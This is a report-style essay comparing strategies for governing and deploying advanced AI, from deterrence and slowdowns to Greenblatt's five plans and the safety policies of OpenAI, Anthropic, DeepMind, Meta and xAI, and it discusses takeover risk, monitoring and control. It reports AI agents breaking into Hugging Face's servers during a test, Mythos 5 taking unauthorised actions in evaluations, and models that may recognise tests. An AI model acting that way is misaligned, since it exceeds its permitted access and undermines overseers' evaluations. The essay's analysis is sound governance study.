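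MAIM also has no obvious end point. It can delay superintelligence, but nobody has to use the delay for alignment, and rivals might regard a large alignment project as a cover for something else. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes adding an international organisation to control computing resources. That would give countries a way to proceed together, but it would require much of the agreement that MAIM was meant to make unnecessary.

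### What would a slowdown cost?

Slowing AI down also delays whatever good it would have done. About 60 million people die each year. If an aligned superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay means 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points.

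Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent could easily believe that the first few years of delay would reduce it enough to justify waiting. For someone who puts it at 1 percent, even a one-year delay would have to remove more than a third of the danger. Later years probably help less, because researchers will have dealt with the easier problems first. Alexander adds that nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible while people wait, and that AI might have prevented them. He thinks these risks are a reason to limit any delay to decades at most.

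Control over the world's chips would also be a form of political power. Officials who license data centres could refuse licences to their opponents, and inspectors who can see what every large computer is doing could spy on dissidents. MIRI rates the risk of lock-in, or permanent misrule, as medium even in its preferred scenario. The danger grows with time, because a limit on computing power has to cover smaller and smaller machines as algorithms improve. Alexander says that stopping technical progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", which he gives as a reason to finish within a few decades.

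Zvi replies that restrictions can be burdensome without being authoritarian, and that Plan A is designed to keep them small. Plan A's openness also helps, and Barak, who distrusts any scheme that reserves the best models for a few, praised it for spreading information and access widely. A full Halt couldn't offer new models to everyone, but if officials obeyed it too, they wouldn't control more powerful models than the public has.

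### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Calls to slow down came from inside the industry in 2026. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot bind a company that refuses to sign or later decides to withdraw.

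The US and China have agreed to talk about AI. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that the US had established the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

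Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result was an agreement, reported by Bessent, that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Bessent said the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The details of the incident channel were still unsettled (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

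None of these commitments limits how capable either country's AI may become. A rule about military decisions wouldn't prevent a company from training a misaligned superintelligence for civilian use. At a summit in Shenzhen the same day, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He came close to refusing Plan A directly, although he also said people must manage AI's "bad elements" very carefully.

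Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, his reason is that the US is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This weakens the AI Futures Project's argument that China would welcome an enforced tie, because a country that expects to win has no reason to accept one.

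The incident channel could still be a step toward a treaty. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. A treaty would require far more than this, but it would also require governments to know what their own companies are doing. But OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, so a reporting rule alone might not have warned a government any earlier.

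## Is one plan needed, or different plans for different circumstances?

A treaty needs willing governments, and automated alignment research needs a lead over competitors. Nobody knows which of these the first developer of AGI will have, so people who work on the problem disagree about whether to look for one carefully checked plan.

Yudkowsky thinks the lack of a plan is itself a bad sign. The version of *AGI Ruin* that MIRI publishes ends by describing worlds that survive. They "have plans", and the important people in them look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics. They also started earlier, and half of the people who would have gone into string theory worked on alignment instead. Yudkowsky expects many worlds like this to die anyway, because the problem is hard to solve on the first try. He complains that nobody trying to build AGI puts as much effort into finding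 technical faults as engineers do when double-checking an ordinary bridge.

Karnofsky prefers to speak of a playbook rather than a plan. Starting a company requires a plan, because doing nothing is certain to fail. He thinks AI risk is different, because humanity has some chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one stops growing. He also thinks several kinds of work can each improve that chance even if people neglect the others.

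Suppose, for illustration, that four projects each have a 20 percent chance of success. If survival requires all four to succeed, the chance of survival is 0.16 percent, and doubling one project's chance of success raises it only to 0.32 percent. If any one success is enough, the chance of survival is 59 percent, and the same improvement raises it to 69 percent. In the first case, work on a single project is nearly worthless without a plan for the other three. In the second, people can reasonably choose the project that suits them best, which is roughly Karnofsky's advice.

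### The four plays

| Kind of work | What a small success might bring | What a large success might bring | Karnofsky's main worry, or one he reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | More accurate feedback in training, or one convincing demonstration of a deceptive system | A cheap method that still works on systems far more capable than people | AI becomes very powerful before there are aligned human-level systems to help |
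| Standards and monitoring | Leading companies adopt a vague, voluntary standard that others find awkward to reject | Governments turn it into law, and the US imposes it abroad through sanctions, threats or cyberattacks | Companies game the standard, or it slows only the careful ones |
| A successful, careful AI company | Money for safety work, and good practices that rivals copy | A lead of several months, which the company spends on automated alignment research and on showing that the danger is real | The company could do enormous harm, and outsiders can't easily tell whether to trust its leaders |
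| Information security | Even a state needs months to steal a powerful system | Perhaps an environment secure enough to contain misaligned AI significantly more capable than people, though probably not without limit | Many people think protection against theft is hopeless |

The White House accord of September 2026 looks like a small success of the second kind. Karnofsky expected that once several leading companies committed to a standard, those that refused would find it harder to attract staff and customers. It is too early to tell whether the accord will have that effect.

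Karnofsky considers the third play the riskiest. Until AI systems are dangerous, a company can always argue that it must move fast now in order to do good later, and an outsider can't tell whether it will ever stop making that argument. Karnofsky disclosed a conflict of interest here, since his wife is president of Anthropic and held large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic.

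The plays also depend on each other. The third needs the fourth, because a careful company loses its lead if its model is stolen. None of the four deals with Wei Dai's worry that AI will speed up technology more than wisdom.

### Success without dignity

Karnofsky believes that failure isn't certain, and he illustrates this with a story he calls "success without dignity", a reference to Yudkowsky's writing about dying with more or less dignity. The story assumes that from 2023 onwards, the research fields and communities concerned with misaligned AI don't grow, gain influence or make any surprising discoveries.

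First, developers get lucky with systems at about the human level. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already have a good idea of what its supervisor wants. A little more training could then make it act on that idea, provided that deceiving the supervisor is harder than doing the job. It also helps that companies take ordinary precautions, perhaps mainly because they fear lawsuits. They try hard to provoke bad behaviour from their systems, and they train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous.

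Aligned systems then outnumber misaligned ones, and many copies of them work on safety. Many also work on capabilities, but Karnofsky doesn't think alignment research has to keep up with capabilities research for long. It might be enough to find one alignment method that takes few resources and works at every level of capability, to demonstrate a danger that persuades governments to act, or to build AI so good at repairing security flaws that people can contain even very capable systems. After that, the aligned side uses its numbers to keep misaligned systems rare.

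Karnofsky admits that this is vague and easy to criticise, and he doesn't want it to make anyone relax. He claims a "nontrivial" chance of success under these assumptions, meaning more than about 10 percent, so failure could still be much more likely than success. He compares society's defences to a mosquito net with large holes, because someone sleeping under it might still avoid malaria.

He considers three arguments that the story is hopeless: AI may too quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, reaching human-level ability may give AI ambitious goals of its own, and a few misaligned systems may be able to defeat many aligned ones. He gives each less than a 50 percent chance of being right. But if each has a 40 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is only 22 percent. They probably aren't independent, and one of them could be right without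 making catastrophe certain. Still, rejecting each argument separately supports optimism less than it seems to.

One of the lucky conditions has also changed. In 2023 Karnofsky was somewhat reassured that the best models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and it has. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face partly to training that rewarded agents for probing systems they should have left alone. The attack might have been the demonstration of danger that the story depends on, but no government has responded by limiting how capable AI may become.

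### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think planning for superintelligence is a mistake. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between better AI methods, the products people build with them, and the slow changes in how people and organisations work. For example, factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

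Where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption is even slower. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which meant the doctor already suspected it.

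Narayanan and Kapoor's view of catastrophic risk depends on a distinction between capability and power. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they want to keep it from becoming arbitrarily powerful. In their account, people who expect superintelligence concentrate instead on giving an arbitrarily powerful system the right goals. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, organisations would audit their systems, give each one only the access its task requires, and install automatic shut-offs like those in stock markets. They expect controlling AI to become a large part of most people's jobs.

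They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements settled the question. They argue that an AI would have to behave well in many small jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

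They also doubt that competition necessarily makes AI dangerous. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they concede that social media went differently, because it was hard to prove which harms the companies had caused.

So their strategy is resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage from shocks whose nature nobody can predict. They reject nonproliferation, or restricting who may have powerful AI, because it concentrates power and because a flaw in one model affects everybody if everyone relies on a few. They add in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that restrictions gain only a few months before open models catch up, and that governments would have to keep tightening them to gain more time.

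### Does the evidence from 2026 support them?

AI mostly looks normal in its effects on the economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees with them about jobs, because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable.

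People also often leave new capabilities unused. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan citing 2025 figures from OpenAI's chief executive, which showed that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users used one available capability on a given day. In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan reported that AI agents had become much more accurate over about 24 months but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them, which would make it much less useful to a business.

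The evidence on AI development itself fits less well. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology (2026), examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. But Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-writers accepted that there is growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went much further in *Import AI 458* (2026), writing that people might soon build an AI able to develop its own successor, and that this would transform the economy.

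Narayanan now says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he expects the economic effects to be slow. An AI might design a drug overnight, but developing a treatment often involves clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years. He also thinks AI is still much better at work a computer can check than at creative research.

This is a good argument about how soon AI will cure diseases or replace lawyers, but a much weaker one about how soon AI could become dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker can use a technology to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. The same applies to a misaligned system. OpenAI's agents didn't have to earn trust through a series of small jobs before they broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. If AI companies use their most capable systems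 internally, a system can reach a dangerous position before the rest of the economy begins to adopt it.

The attack supports much of their practical advice. Narrower access and better monitoring might have stopped it, and OpenAI found the agents and changed its training, much as they would have predicted. They would say engineers normally deal with accidents this way. The AI Futures Project, which produced the 2026 Plan A, disputes that control is enough without alignment and that a risk deserves low priority because it is speculative. A speculative risk may be zero, but it may also be large, and a system that hides its intentions could pass the small tests meant to reveal them.

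Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local institutions to act, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge is another weakness. The US government has done little of what they recommend. Project Glasswing ran into the same difficulty when it found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers could repair them.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the Princeton authors disagree partly because they expect different circumstances. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) instead gives a plan for each of several levels of political will to address the danger. A fifth plan, E, is for when there is almost none.

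| Plan | Who supports the effort | Time for safety work | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Invest heavily in safety and raise AI capabilities slowly |
| B | The US government | One to three years | Concentrate on safety while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Spend the lead on misalignment, then make a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
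| D | A small team inside a company | Little, if any | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems, and prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create the political will for one of the other plans |

More time allows different kinds of work. With ten years, researchers could try to understand in detail how AI systems reason, and start again if the first approach fails. A company with six months would do better to use methods that already work and test them on the systems it has. The team in Plan D can't delay a release, so it has to ask for measures undemanding enough that the company won't refuse.

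Even Plan C looks optimistic given current leads. The median model stays at the top for about seven weeks, less than the two-month minimum in Greenblatt's range. A company might be further ahead with models it hasn't released, or might persuade its nearest rivals to wait. Otherwise, a leader that took the danger seriously would be willing to follow Plan C but would have hardly more time than under Plan D.

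Greenblatt estimates a 7 percent risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. The overall risk depends on how likely each situation is. The next table uses his two estimates, and all the other numbers in it are invented.

| Plan | Chance of being in this situation | Risk of takeover | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 7% | 0.7 points |
| B | 15% | 15% | 2.3 points |
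| C | 25% | 30% | 7.5 points |
| D | 30% | 50% | 15 points |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15 points |

The total risk is about 40 percent. Making Plan D a fifth safer would reduce it by 3 points, while making Plan A a fifth safer would reduce it by only 0.14 points. This illustrates why Greenblatt advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Plan E adds as much risk as Plan D in this example, but better safety methods would help little under Plan E because nobody would be using them.

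People can also reduce the overall risk by making safer situations more likely. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan B would reduce it by 1.75 points, even if neither plan became safer. People therefore have to divide their effort between building political will and improving safety methods, and nobody has good enough numbers to say which deserves more.

A plan with several branches also needs a way to tell which branch applies. A company may not know whether its lead is two months or nine, because rivals keep their best systems secret. If it believes it has nine months but has only two, it will still be in the middle of its safety work when a rival catches up. Doing the most valuable work first would be safer, because whatever the company had finished by then would be of some use.

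### How much risk may a plan carry?

Even Greenblatt's best case leaves a 7 percent chance that AI takes over. Few people would board a plane with a 7 percent chance of crashing, and most people exposed to the risk from AI have not agreed to it.

Yudkowsky would accept much worse odds, up to a 50 percent chance that a decisive task kills more than a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting away from near-certain death. Once developers can do that, he thinks, they could probably get the risk of killing everybody below 5 percent with only a little more effort. So accepting 50 percent doesn't mean he thinks it would be sensible to stop there.

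Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, once gave a talk on a plan that he thought might leave a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI takeover. If a takeover killed everyone, that risk would mean 800 million to 1.6 billion expected deaths. The risk had come to feel low to him because his estimate had once been much higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with more pessimistic people. Conversations with Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, changed his mind, and he later called the plan "objectively unacceptable".

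An unacceptable plan may still be the best one available. If a company with a 20 percent risk stops, and a rival with a 50 percent risk takes its place, stopping has made things worse. The company might then have reason to continue, but it should not treat the matter as settled. It should tell governments and the public what risk it believes it is taking, since they may be able to stop both companies.

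Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record for AI takeover, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. That is a fair objection to a government banning AI research because of one group's estimate. But the same principle also counts against companies, because a developer exposes people to the consequences of its belief that its system is safe enough, even though they can reasonably reject that belief.

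### What to prepare before anyone knows

Some preparations are useful no matter who turns out to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, rules for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. LawAI, which researches law and AI, argues for "optionality", or preparations that would help in a broad range of scenarios. LawAI assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such AI will be able to do. *Radical Optionality* makes the same case and stresses that governments need the institutional capacity to govern such systems.

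The table below applies this idea to Greenblatt's plans and to the possibility that AI is a normal technology. The classification is this report's own judgement.

| Preparation | Where it helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Everywhere | They reveal faults, and may create political will where there is none |
| Security for model weights | Plans A to D, and somewhat if AI is normal | A thief can end a lead or start a secret project |
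| AI tools for alignment research | Plans A to D | Every plan with safety work can use them, and short plans need them ready in advance |
| Equipment to verify a treaty | Mainly Plan A | Rival governments need to check on each other |
| A company rule for spending its lead | Mainly Plan C | In Plans A and B governments decide, and in D there is hardly any lead to spend |
| A ranked list of very cheap safety measures | Mainly Plan D | A small team must know what to ask for first |
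| Open release of powerful models | If AI is normal | It spreads power and helps defenders, but could make a superintelligence harder to control |

The real conflict is in the last row. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend promoting them cautiously while being ready to change course. But a government that allows a model's weights to be released can't reverse that decision later, as it could with a restriction. Even people who think AI will probably turn out to be normal therefore have a reason for some caution about the most capable models, though a restriction can also be hard to remove once companies or officials benefit from it.

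Preparing for a single case can also be worthwhile, especially if the preparation takes as long as getting the equipment ready to verify a treaty. In the invented example above, replacing Plan D with Plan A lowers the risk by 43 points. If having the equipment ready made that switch 1 percentage point more likely, it would lower the overall risk by 0.43 points. That is about three times the reduction from making Plan A a fifth safer.

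## Have the leading developers published a workable strategy?

Some of the most useful preparations, such as a rule for how to use a lead over competitors, are up to the companies that may build AGI first. Outsiders can judge those preparations only if the companies describe them, and in 2022 people at MIRI began pressing the companies to do so.

### The challenge of 2022

In December 2022 Rob Bensinger wrote up a challenge that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to publicize. They praised OpenAI for having a plan and making it public in the recently published *Our approach to alignment research*, and they asked Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. They disagreed with the plan itself, which Bensinger described as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. A company could include several branches in its plan if it expected to settle important questions later, and it could leave the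 sensitive parts vague. But the plan had to be more concrete than building AGI and trusting the company to be conscientious afterwards.

The main reason for writing a plan was that it puts a company's crucial assumptions in one place. Staff can then notice that two assumptions conflict, or that one has turned out to be false and the plan has to change. Publishing plans would also let companies compete to have the most sensible one. Yudkowsky's impression at the time was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one.

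One commenter said he would be very surprised if either company had done very little thinking about strategy, but less surprised if they had no agreed view or no document setting it out. That sounds realistic for a large company. But a company without an agreed view hasn't settled what to do when a rival is two months behind, and outsiders can't find the mistakes in a plan they have never seen.

Other commenters complained that Bensinger hadn't shown the companies a draft. He replied that having to check with them first would discourage criticism, and offered to publicise any answer that proved MIRI wrong.

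### OpenAI's plan and its later rules

In 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which covers much more than alignment research. OpenAI planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people and governments could adjust gradually while the stakes were low. It hoped this would reduce the number of situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. It also planned to use AI, first to help people evaluate and monitor complex models, and later to suggest new alignment methods.

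OpenAI's charter has a clause about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. The company also expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It wanted independent audits before releases, public standards for when to stop a training run, and government visibility into the largest runs.

The weak part of OpenAI's strategy was its stopping rule. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing models shifted. It didn't specify what evidence would convince it that the balance had shifted, or what it would do instead. Gradual release also helps with Yudkowsky's concern about the first critical try only if lessons from weak systems carry over to one that could take control.

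OpenAI has since removed one of the safeguards it listed. In 2023 it capped its shareholders' returns, partly so that nobody would be tempted to deploy something catastrophic for profit. It gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability for individual models and the safeguards each level requires. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI applies the new framework's risk assessments to released models and, in some cases, assesses the risk that models it uses internally will get around human oversight. Internal use matters for deployment strategy because most of the agents that attacked Hugging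 Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally reviews this framework at least once a year and uses outside evaluators to test its safeguards. But a year is a long time at the current pace of AI development. Less than three months after publishing the framework in May, OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

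OpenAI's current answer to the problem of rivals is mainly political. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone, and asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what a model can do. Such rules would also bind OpenAI's American competitors, which no company policy can do. In the meantime, the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework leaves OpenAI room to loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

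### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic used to have a stopping rule that didn't depend on what rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version explains that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. This is the inaction risk that Karnofsky describes, and it is now part of company policy. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

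The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state or an insider such as the chief executive, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the system is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its AI development, alignment assessments and published risk reports. It does not guarantee that these measures will make such advanced AI safe.

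A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress in AI doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling here means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

In July Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the second test's threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress decline enough to keep the overall pace the same. That makes sense for a test meant to catch runaway acceleration. But Anthropic's promises to delay apply only above this threshold, so AI could do most of the company's research without triggering them. A separate threshold covers possibly misaligned systems in sensitive positions, but for those Anthropic promises to report on the risk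 and expects, but does not guarantee, that it will be able to argue the risk is low.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also takes judgement. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the earlier policy's research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

### When would Anthropic still wait?

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model above the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.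 If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise applies in a situation much like the present one, with one careful rival, one careless rival and nobody more than two months ahead. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and its competitors wouldn't all be careful. The policy has stated explicitly since April that Anthropic may still pause in such a case, and adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. But this is the case that makes deployment strategy difficult, and Anthropic's commitment is weakest here.

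Even when the first promise applies, it may not gain much time. If Anthropic is seven weeks ahead and considers a lead of under four weeks insignificant (the policy gives no threshold, so this one is invented), it has promised a delay of at most three weeks.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously defends the change. GovAI argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Zvi is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

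GovAI is right that a false promise can be worse than none, since governments and rivals might rely on it. But an unconditional promise also let others count on Anthropic before they had made any commitment themselves, which a conditional promise can't do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now make some of their caution depend on their competitors' caution. This could help keep both companies careful if each can see that the other is, but if either suspects the other of being careless, both policies allow less caution.

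The policy has already had some practical effect. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Pausing general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally.

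### Who decides, and who checks?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a model is safe enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's ordinary ownership, must also approve the risk report. This rule is sensible because that argument is a tempting excuse, and the extra approvals make it harder to use.

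Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model above the research threshold and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. The Trust approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic calls this an experiment and hopes reviews will finish earlier in future.

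Other checks apply more widely. At least 200 employees see an unredacted version of each report. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic also lists METR, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, among the organisations that have tested its models.

### A roadmap without an alignment goal

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says that it will grade itself against these public goals, but that they are not hard commitments.

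Some of the developers' published plans have worked well. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company achieved this almost three months early. An automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight test questions and three generations of filters. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months.

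Anthropic did less well on its alignment goal, which was due on 1 October. It kept its constitution, the document describing how its models should behave, public and up to date, and it made more use of methods for looking inside a model. But it tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also ran a new check of its training data, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which goals would be most useful for alignment.

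Dropping a check that finds nothing new is reasonable, and Anthropic continues to assess its models' alignment, but the timing is awkward. In the same roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but not necessarily all, and its main security goal isn't due until July 2027. The company could therefore have an automated researcher before it has finished securing its systems, and perhaps before it has chosen a new alignment goal.

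In October, Anthropic added two goals that extend beyond its own models. One is to propose, by 15 December, how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The other is to publish, by 15 January 2027, a set of options for governments that want to control the pace of AI development, or to explain why it decided not to. Anthropic's existing proposals focus on blocking dangerous releases. It now thinks that may not be enough, because automated research could move too fast for both safety measures and governments.

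### Safety cases

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for a safety case, which is a strong argument for safety, instead of a fixed list of precautions. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and suggests them for both AI companies' own rules and government regulation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI as still young.

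Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. The second claim concerns a real problem, since the report covers Mythos 5, which took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July tests.

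The third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Each line of evidence alone supports only a weaker conclusion, from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely".

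Together they can still make a strong case, but shared assumptions are as much of a problem here as in automated alignment research. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and each of four findings is three times as likely if it is aligned. If the findings are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to 0.3 percent. If all four depend on the same assumption and so amount to one finding, it falls only to about 8 percent. That assumption could be, for example, that the model doesn't recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

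Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. That may catch mistakes, but it isn't an independent check, because the assessment is about Claude models.

A safety case can help a developer meet the first requirement for a workable strategy, that the AI must not be more capable than people can align. It doesn't help with the others. Even a perfect safety case for Mythos 5 would not make a rival's model safer or give Anthropic more time.

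### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed technical approach of the three. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers AI as capable as the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. DeepMind wants to use AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone, and to train models on the resulting feedback. In case this fails, DeepMind would also treat the models as potentially hostile, monitoring them and limiting their access. The paper deliberately excludes structural risks, which arise from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact, and which include most of the deployment problem.

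DeepMind also has a Frontier Safety Framework. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, which the company's own governance bodies must approve before general release.

Meta's February 2025 framework focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, so it dealt with misuse more than misalignment. xAI's August 2025 framework did cover loss of control, but its standard was undemanding. xAI would accept a model that was dishonest in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty under pressure.

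### The same questions for three companies

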